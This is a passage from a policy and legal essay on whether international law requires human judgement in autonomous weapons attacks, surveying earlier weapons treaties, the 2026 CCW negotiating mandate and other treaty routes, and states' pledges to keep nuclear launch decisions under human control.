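The wording of the customary rules supports this view less than Article 57 does. Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, but the ICRC's 2005 study of custom places the duties to verify targets, choose weapons and assess proportionality on "each party to the conflict", meaning a state or an armed group. The textual argument from Article 57 is therefore much weaker for the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye, which are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The ICRC could reply that a party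 can act only through people and that it had no reason to consider machines when it wrote the study. Both points are reasonable, but they leave unresolved the objection from Jensen and Kurosaki, who deny that an old assumption about who decides is a legal requirement.

States also had before them a December 2025 draft with a sentence asking them to ensure that a human assessed their legal obligations. The draft doesn't prove that they accepted this duty, because the GGE on LAWS introduced it with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". If the adopted report kept the sentence, that is some evidence for the modest version of the rule. If delegates removed it, the removal would count against the rule only to the extent that they objected to the duty rather than to its wording or the length of the text.

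The strict version, in which a person must judge every strike or judge again when circumstances change, isn't custom and does not appear to be becoming custom. Several states whose participation such a rule would need have used the Harpy for decades with a single judgement before launch. Israel, the United States and Canada all accept that judgement in advance can be enough. The ICRC bases its demand that users assess every possible strike on its interpretation of existing rules, a view that requires no new practice. An opponent can answer that how states apply rules helps determine what they mean, and that states have not applied these rules as the ICRC interprets them.

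Even if practice changed and a strict customary rule formed, it might not bind the United States or Israel, two of the states whose weapons it was meant to govern. The United States has held since at least 2017 that people can comply with the law through their decision to use a weapon. If it keeps saying so, and other governments later accept a duty to judge each strike, it will have a good claim to be exempt as a persistent objector. Israel could make a similar claim if it repeated its view often enough.

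## Whether states will agree on a treaty: earlier weapons bans and the Geneva talks

A treaty could impose the strict duty of human judgement that customary law lacks, but only on the states that joined it. Four earlier treaties, on sea mines, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, show when military powers accept limits on weapons and what happens when they stay out.

### Four earlier bans

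In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that exploded when a ship touched them, and many broke loose. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 that drifting mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people. Britain, with the world's largest fleet and merchant navy, wanted strict limits. Germany resisted, and its delegate, Marschall von Bieberstein, argued that conscience, good sense and a sense of duty would be the surest guides for sailors. These could guide an officer laying a mine, but nobody would be exercising judgement when a fishing boat touched it a month later.

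The convention that came out of the conference mostly regulates how mines work. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them, and anchored ones as soon as they break loose. Another clause forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting merchant ships, which a navy can get round by claiming a second purpose. France and Germany refused to accept even that clause. Russia never signed, and the convention applied only in wars where every belligerent was a party, so it did little to restrain the mining of the North Sea in the First World War. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice drew on the convention's underlying principle when it held that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping.

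The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the fourth protocol to the CCW, came at a much earlier stage in the weapon's development. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban for years against American resistance. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the following month a review conference in Vienna adopted the protocol by consensus. A Chinese company had been offering such a laser for export, but no army depended on one. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued, such as rangefinders, even though these can damage eyes. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, and there is no good evidence that any army has used blinding lasers widely.

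The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons to show that early regulation works. It also describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality", which weakens the comparison. Governments hardly had any blinding lasers when they gave them up, whereas several armies now expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars.

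Landmines are a better guide to what happens when a weapon is already in wide use. A CCW review conference tightened the rules on mines in May 1996 but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW by the end of the following year. The United States joined the negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and its parties have since destroyed more than 55 million of them. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel also never joined. Even so, the United States hardly used such mines in the decades that followed.

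The first withdrawals from the mine ban treaty came after Russia laid mines across much of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. The treaty does not allow a state at war to complete a withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. About 160 states are still parties, but those that left were among the most likely to have to fight a large army.

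A non-delegation rule would come under the same pressure. A government whose enemy jams its data links has a strong reason to let its weapons attack without human approval. Abandoning the rule would also be easier than abandoning the landmine ban. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and now has to make or buy new ones, whereas an army that had kept people in charge of its drones might only have to change a software setting.

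The cluster munitions ban followed the Canadian model. CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a binding instrument in November 2006, Norway started a separate process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Britain had hoped to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave way during the conference, so a process without the largest powers can still change a reluctant military state's position. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out. In 2011 they supported a weaker CCW protocol, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep most newer ones. About 50 states refused it because it would have given new legal approval to weapons that the Dublin treaty banned, and their opposition was enough to block it because the CCW decides by consensus.

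Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. There is no good evidence that any party has used the weapons since the treaty took effect. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which has joined the treaty, have used them against each other, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023.

### Banning a thing and regulating a decision

All four treaties restrict physical objects or their effects. A non-delegation rule governs how someone reaches a decision, so the same weapon might comply with it in one strike and violate it in another. The orchard strike would have complied with a rule requiring a fresh judgement if someone had looked at the footage again, even with the same weapon and the same deaths.

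This makes a non-delegation rule harder to campaign for as well as to define. Supporters of the landmine ban could point to amputees and to fields that nobody could farm, but an attack whose legality no person judged leaves no distinctive injury.

Mines are the closest precedent, because the victim sets off the weapon and nobody makes a judgement at that moment. The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore lawful when a soldier fires it by wire but illegal when a tripwire sets it off. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence extends this distinction from tripwires to sensors.

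The Ottawa treaty requires a person to set off the mine, but doesn't require that person to make a legal judgement. A frightened soldier who fires a Claymore mine at a noise in the dark has complied with the treaty, though perhaps not with the rule of distinction. The treaty also bans a tripwire mine in a place where an officer has carefully established that no civilian will come. Its drafters concluded that no amount of thought beforehand was enough for this weapon. That is much easier to write into a treaty than a standard for how much thought an officer must give to laying a mine.

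The cluster munitions treaty, by contrast, exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The exemption covers certain artillery shells whose submunitions search the ground for vehicles with their own sensors. The drafters in Dublin thus treated weapons that find a target by themselves as safer for civilians than weapons that scatter bomblets over a field. Jensen and the American government could cite this to support their view that autonomy can serve the law.

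Neither treaty settles whether a machine may weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, since neither tripwires nor shells that detect engines involve that judgement. The treaties suggest that negotiators find it easier to limit what a weapon may do than to prescribe what its user must think. The one-hour limit of 1907, an early example, restricts how long a drifting mine can stay armed after a person has lost control of it, without requiring anyone to make a judgement. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration work in the same way.

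### Thirteen years of talks

By the review conference of December 2021, eight years after the CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons, many of them wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the United States, Japan and others blocked any step towards this (The Japan Times, 2021). The ICRC called the conference's decisions "missed opportunities". Campaigners at UNA-UK saw the same conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, but no government led negotiations on a treaty as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

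In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW's parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings a year until 2026 but no mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots criticised this decision in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

Disputes over procedure took up some of the remaining time. The parties had to hold their November 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes this as a tactic Russia had used before. The GGE nevertheless finished its set of elements in September 2026, in a weakened form that all its members could accept. The Seventh Review Conference had to decide in November what to do with it.

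### The proposals before the Review Conference

Governments came to Geneva with very different ideas about legal form. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, gives the fullest account of the proposals for a protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan from seven states to negotiate a protocol within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) covers a slower version from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. The United States set out its plan in a working paper of 4 November, which *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes at some length.

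| Text | Task | Legal form | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate | Binding protocol | 25 days in 2027, with a draft that year |
| Schialer's draft mandate | Negotiate | Protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Develop | Non-binding instrument | Five more years |
| Compromise text, about 2:00 on 21 November | Negotiate by consensus | Instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", legal status open | Two years |
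| Adopted mandate | Elaborate by consensus | Instrument, legal status open | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

Support for binding rules was broad, though counts differ because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument. According to Jurist, halfway through the conference it counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it. These included some substantial arms producers. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Guardian*, lists France, Germany and Italy among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, a call that Britain did not back.

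The American paper argued that governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes. This argument works well for technical standards, such as how to test a sensor, but is weaker for a rule on who must judge an attack, which has no obvious reason to change with each new sensor. The paper also warned that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratified it and those that did not. Any treaty that some states do not ratify has this effect, and armies have operated under two sets of rules on landmines since the 1990s.

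The paper's third argument was that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. This is a reasonable objection to a complete ban, but few governments were asking for one, and a rule about use can be justified without establishing this. The CCW's own mines protocol restricts how armies may use anti-vehicle mines without treating every such mine as unlawful. The paper added that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons, and a protocol could permit those functions while still requiring a person to decide whether the attack is lawful.

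Russia explained its position less fully. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) noted on the opening day that Moscow had not published its position. At the conference, Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. It also cited a 2024 working paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests by consensus. Most of its objections concerned procedure. It blocked the agenda on the Monday, and some formal meetings were cancelled because it objected to the rules of procedure, so much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors.

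### The last night

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the final two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". A new sentence suggested that the text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add rules only where necessary.

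On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It then became an ordinary protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", before the presumption was dropped. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text called for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3:30. The Russian head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which some delegates suspected was a tactic.

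The outcome is less of a Russian and American victory than Løvold suggests. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding text, but it got only two years, and whether the text will be binding is still undecided. The task has also advanced from formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", in the United Nations wording of the previous mandate, to producing the instrument itself. Supporters of a treaty lost more, since they gave up the protocol, the word "negotiate" and any promise of prohibitions.

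The loss of "elaborate" matters least. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal that Russia itself had led, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's names only an instrument, so the experts could finish the text in 2028 and governments could still disagree about whether it should be legally binding. A single state can block agreement in the expert group, and again when the parties decide on the legal form.

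The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement and told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons IHL allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). If the experts approach the task this way, they will sort weapons into categories, as earlier treaties did, and may say little about who applies the law. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The fairest verdict may be that of a diplomat from a country that supports new law, who said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

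### A protocol within the CCW

The main attraction of a CCW protocol is the range of states that might join it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine are all parties to the convention, and in 2025 the United States called the GGE "the best forum" for work on the subject. Several of these states would probably stay out of the other routes from the start.

Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it. Its resistance suggests that it expects a protocol to affect it even if it doesn't join, for example by making its weapons harder to sell, influencing customary law, or giving critics a standard to cite. If so, supporters cannot win Russia over just by pointing out that it need not sign.

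This membership leads to weak rules. Any text that all 128 parties accept by 2028 will probably require human judgement without specifying when a person must exercise it or what they must know. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003. It is also limited to conventional weapons, so a rule for software that only recommends targets would be difficult to fit in, and a rule for courts would be impossible.

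Negotiations in the CCW can start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask the others for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 parties, he must convene a conference open to all states. According to the campaign, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. If two of them withdrew their support, the group would be one short of a majority, although other supporters of a treaty might make up the difference.

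Article 8 may not prevent a veto, because it requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would therefore argue that they could still block the result. Supporters might dispute that reading, but their negotiation would begin with an argument about whether it could end in a vote.

### A treaty without the major military powers

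The governments that want binding rules could instead negotiate outside the UN, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider this. The governments could then decide by vote, which would let them adopt a precise text. They could also go beyond the CCW and cover decision-support systems or police use. The landmine treaty took only 14 months from Canada's invitation to signature, and the cluster munitions treaty took 22 months from Norway's first conference.

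But most of the states now developing or using autonomous weapons would probably not join a treaty. Supporters reply that the landmine treaty also changed behaviour among states that did not join, and American practice is some evidence for this. That effect depended partly on revulsion at a weapon people could recognise. An army outside a non-delegation treaty could tell critics that a person approves every strike, and outsiders would find this much harder to check than whether it had laid mines.

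Alliances would cause a further difficulty. The cluster munitions treaty lets its parties fight beside states that still use the weapon, which is manageable because the munitions belong to one ally or another. Decisions are harder to divide between allies. If a German officer in a joint headquarters approves targets selected by an American system, and an American aircraft attacks them, a treaty on delegating legal judgement would have to specify whether the officer must make the full legal judgement or may rely on an ally who has no such duty.

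The new CCW mandate will probably delay any separate process. Governments that have just agreed to two more years of talks may be reluctant to start a rival negotiation before 2028, and opponents can tell them to wait for the result. If the talks fail, the campaign for a treaty outside the CCW will be stronger than it was in 2021, but armies will have spent two more years developing doctrine and buying weapons that the treaty would restrict.

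### The General Assembly

The General Assembly offers a middle course, because it includes every UN member and can decide by vote. Iran, Egypt and North Korea, which are not parties to the CCW, could take part. The Assembly can also address policing, border control and human rights, so it could cover the use of autonomous weapons outside war. The large majorities for its resolutions on the subject suggest that a proposal to open negotiations could pass, though some governments that support talks in Geneva might not vote to move them.

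The Arms Trade Treaty shows how the two forums can work in sequence. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a nearly finished text at a UN conference that decided by consensus. A week later, the treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia and China abstained, though China joined the treaty seven years later. The United States signed it but never ratified it. If the GGE produces a good text in 2028 and only a few states object, supporters could likewise take it to the General Assembly.

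The manoeuvre works only if the text is strong before the vote. Negotiators who hope for consensus until the last night tend to weaken the text to get it, as they did in Geneva in September and November. The Assembly could then adopt a text whose precise duties had been removed to satisfy states that voted against it anyway. Supporters could avoid this by keeping a stronger draft and deciding in advance when to stop making concessions.

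A treaty adopted by the General Assembly would bind only the states that ratified it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a nuclear weapons ban treaty that the Assembly had commissioned, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore end up with much the same membership as an independent one, but it would have the UN's authority, and a wider group of states would help draft it.

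States can take both routes. For landmines, the CCW protocol sets modest limits that bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, while the Ottawa treaty bans the weapons for most other states. When Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left the ban, they were still bound by the protocol's limits. States could likewise adopt a general duty of human judgement in the CCW and a precise one elsewhere. But if the weak rule comes first, its supporters can present it as sufficient, as they tried to do with cluster munitions in 2011.

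### A political text

Governments that will not accept a treaty may still sign a pledge. In the most prominent new proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

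The G20 is well suited to such a pledge because its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Türkiye. Israel and Ukraine are not members, so two of the states with the most experience of using AI in war would have to join separately. A pledge would also suit the United States, which prefers non-binding rules, and leaders could agree on one within a year. However, the G20 works by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, so Russia could weaken the Compact's wording as it weakened the mandate in Geneva.

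The Compact covers AI in general, so it is the only one of the four current proposals that might reach courts and benefit offices as well as armed forces. But the phrase "human oversight" can also describe an official signing a list of decisions that a machine has prepared. If Britain added its own demand for human judgement in applying the law to the Compact, and specified that approving a system's output does not by itself count as judgement, the pledge would be closer to a non-delegation rule than the mandate adopted in Geneva is, though it would not legally bind any state.

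## Human control of nuclear launch decisions as a precedent

The United States, China, Britain and France could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but all four have pledged that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A supporter of a non-delegation rule can reasonably ask why they should not promise the same for other attacks. The answer depends on exactly what they reserved for humans and how little they gave up by doing so.

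### From warning to launch

The American procedure is the best known. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and software estimates where the missile will land. Officers then assess the warning, mainly by checking whether ground radars show the same missiles. If they judge it credible, the president joins an emergency conference, hears prepared options and may authorise one. An intercontinental missile arrives after about half an hour, which may leave the president ten minutes to choose. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave less. A launch order goes to crews on land, in submarines and in bombers, who check its codes and carry it out. No other official has to agree with the president, who may also order a launch when there is no warning of an attack.

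Machines already do most of the work of detecting missile launches, and they guide American missiles once they are fired. AI could do more of the assessment by combining data from many sensors, and could help prepare the options for a response. The president would still authorise any American launch, but might do so because a program had rated the warning as almost certainly genuine. Davidovic's agent, which decides which cameras to trust before a commander sees anything, raises the same problem on a much smaller scale.

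Speakers at a forum before the December 2026 conference on the nuclear ban treaty also warned that AI could leave decision-makers with less time to weigh their options in a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). This isn't inevitable, since software that cut the assessment from five minutes to one would give the president four more minutes to think. But that gain would disappear if the other side's forces also became faster, or if advisers started to treat a quick answer as a reason for a quick launch.

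### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that received the satellite data, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new and he distrusted it, and that ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors.

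Historians broadly accept this much, though the details of Petrov's reasoning come mainly from Petrov. Whether he prevented a nuclear war is far less certain. He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and the country's leaders would have had to order retaliation while the radars still showed nothing. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits what is known of the procedure. On the other hand, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations with Washington were very bad, and waiting for the radars would have used up much of the time available to respond.

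The case is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error, at least when they have some independent knowledge and a second source to check. People also caught false alarms in the American system in 1979, when someone had loaded a training exercise, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. But these officers have never faced a real attack, so their record is the same as that of someone who dismissed every alarm without looking.

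Petrov also made a factual judgement rather than a legal one. He had to decide whether missiles were in the air, and nobody asked him whether a Soviet response would cause excessive civilian harm.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed everyone entitled to give the order. The main accounts come from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, and from the American writers Bruce Blair and David Hoffman. They describe a system that the leadership would switch on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. These officers could fire command rockets, which would broadcast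 launch orders to the surviving missiles while flying over them.

Perimeter entered service in 1985, after a full test the previous November. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, the original "Dead Hand", but did not build it. The popular description of Perimeter as a machine that launches by itself goes beyond the evidence. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in operation. Outsiders do not know how it works today, including how much the officers in the bunker can see or whether they are free to refuse.

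If the accounts are right, Perimeter kept a human at the last step and would comply with a pledge that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the officers in the bunker would know little more than that the system's conditions had been met, so they could hardly weigh the military advantage of destroying a particular base against the deaths in the city beside it. British prime ministers deal with the same danger by writing sealed letters to the commanders of missile submarines, who open them only if the government has been destroyed. A letter may order retaliation, in which case the human judgement may be several years old, or it may leave the choice to the commander, who would make it with almost no information.

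### What the nuclear states have promised

The wordings differ more than their shared reference to humans suggests.

| Text | What it keeps under human control | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political understanding, which each government published separately |
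| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | National statute, but only a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | The "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Recommendation, although it uses the word "demands" |

The 2022 pledge covers more of the launch procedure than other commitments do because it includes the actions that inform a decision. On a natural reading, people must take part in assessing a warning, so it would not be enough for a president to approve a program's conclusion. But the three governments promised only "control and involvement", and each of them decides which actions are critical. They made the pledge in a working paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called it long-standing policy, which makes it poor evidence that they consider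 themselves legally bound. The pledge has, however, outlasted a change of US president. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three governments, repeats it almost word for word.

The understanding between Biden and Xi is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, so a leader who ordered a launch on a machine's false warning would still comply with it. It is important because it includes China, which had not joined the three Western governments in their 2022 commitment. American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar one. In Lima the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words and urges other states to make similar declarations.

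The American act declares that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A system that launched unless somebody stopped it would violate that principle. However, the act provides no way to enforce the policy, and a later Congress can change it. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

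### The vote on AI in nuclear command

Mexico proposed the General Assembly's resolution. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, connects it with a regional tradition that began in 1967, when Latin American states created a nuclear-weapon-free zone by treaty. The region wants to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, but the resolution accepts that some command systems will integrate it. The resolution demands human control and oversight of these systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies under which the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

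The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations summary. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. About 69 per cent of participating states supported the resolution, compared with 93 per cent for that month's resolution on autonomous weapons.

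Oddly, four governments that had promised human control declined to vote for it. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then immediately restated the promise. Some states without nuclear weapons had similar reservations. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Japan explains that it abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought that the text ignored what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

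A government could sincerely hold these objections to the drafting, but Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back". The resolution also covers the whole command system and asks governments to publish how they keep control of it, whereas the nuclear states' own pledges let them decide what to disclose. The most likely explanation is that the nuclear states accept human control as their own policy but do not want other states to define it. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

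### Russia and the others

Russia is the most important state without a comparable pledge. The resolution names only the United States, China, Britain and France as having made one. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This provision reserves the decision to a person, but it allocates power within the Russian state and was not written as a promise about AI.

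India's 2003 doctrine similarly allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, and Pakistan has a National Command Authority for such decisions. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily publish a policy on who may launch them.

North Korea comes closest to rejecting human control of launch decisions. Its law of September 2022 says a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This may mean that officers would carry out a plan without waiting for further orders, rather than that a machine would launch the strike. Even on that reading, the judgement comes before the attack, and nobody has to make another one afterwards.

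The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a way to bring the pledges together. By the time of its review conference in New York in April and May 2026, all five nuclear-weapon states it recognises except Russia had promised human control in some form. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any party can block one, as Russia did in 2022. An adopted document records political commitments but does not amend the treaty.

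The 2026 review did not settle the matter. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 countries committed to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. They reject the ban treaty as a whole, so their absence doesn't show that they oppose human control. But the call is weak evidence of what they accept, because it came from states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

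### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

A much broader understanding may have emerged in November 2026, when Trump met Xi at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The main American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November after returning from the meeting. In his remarks, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

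AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, neither country should begin a major operation unless a person is involved. The first version would cover the strike on a single gun in the orchards, but the other two probably would not. None of them requires a human to make the decision, and the first describes the AI as making it, with a person involved in some way.

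China's account of the Shenzhen meeting was more general. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that it used the phrase "always under human control". The phrase applies to AI in general, and a government could satisfy it merely by being able to switch a system off. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, takes the phrase from coverage of Xi's earlier talks with Trump in Washington in September, when Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Thorbecke also reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

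The two accounts are compatible but describe different commitments. Bessent referred to human involvement in military decisions, while China referred to control of the technology. According to Voice of America's November report on the talks, no written statement released afterwards included the agreement Bessent described. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The 2024 understanding was also only political, but both governments published the same point, so the General Assembly could quote it and others can hold them to it, which is not yet possible with the Shenzhen agreement.

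The wider politics also suggest caution. The day before Bessent's interview, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Still, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If one country's autonomous weapon attacked the other's ship, such a channel would let the governments ask whether a person had ordered the attack. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could write down what they had agreed.

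### Why the nuclear promise was cheap

The nuclear pledges show that rivals can reserve a decision for humans by naming that decision, without first agreeing on a definition of AI or trusting each other. This is an advantage over the Geneva talks, where governments have spent years debating what counts as an autonomous weapon.

But each nuclear state would want human control even if no other state promised it. A leader who let a machine launch would be giving away the greatest power of the office, and a mistaken launch could destroy the leader's own country. A state therefore gives up very little by rejecting automation. Still, Perimeter and the North Korean law show that a state has some reason to automate retaliation if it fears losing its leaders in a first strike. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider such a system, but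 this remains a minority view.

Conventional war reverses these incentives, because jamming and speed give armies reasons to bypass human approval. States have their own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, so their restraint is weak evidence of a customary rule and no evidence that they would accept a duty that harmed their interests.

A more basic gap in the pledges is that none of them mentions law. Suppose a president, in a rage, orders a nuclear attack on a city for no military purpose. The attack would plainly be unlawful, but every pledge in the table would be kept, because a human controlled, informed and executed the decision. Or suppose the president asks a language model whether an attack would be proportionate, accepts the answer without thinking and gives the order. The president has then delegated the legal judgement, and nothing in the 2024 understanding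 seems to forbid that. The 2022 pledge might, if the model's answer counts as critical to informing the decision.

American practice partly fills the gap. The Pentagon's 2013 guidance requires nuclear plans to apply distinction and proportionality, and military lawyers review the options in advance. General John Hyten, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. The procedure therefore includes legal judgement, but mostly before a crisis. A lawyer who approved an attack on a missile base two years earlier could not have known that refugees would be camping beside it. The orchard strike raised the same problem, but here far more lives are at stake and there are perhaps ten minutes to notice it.

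### What carries over to conventional attacks

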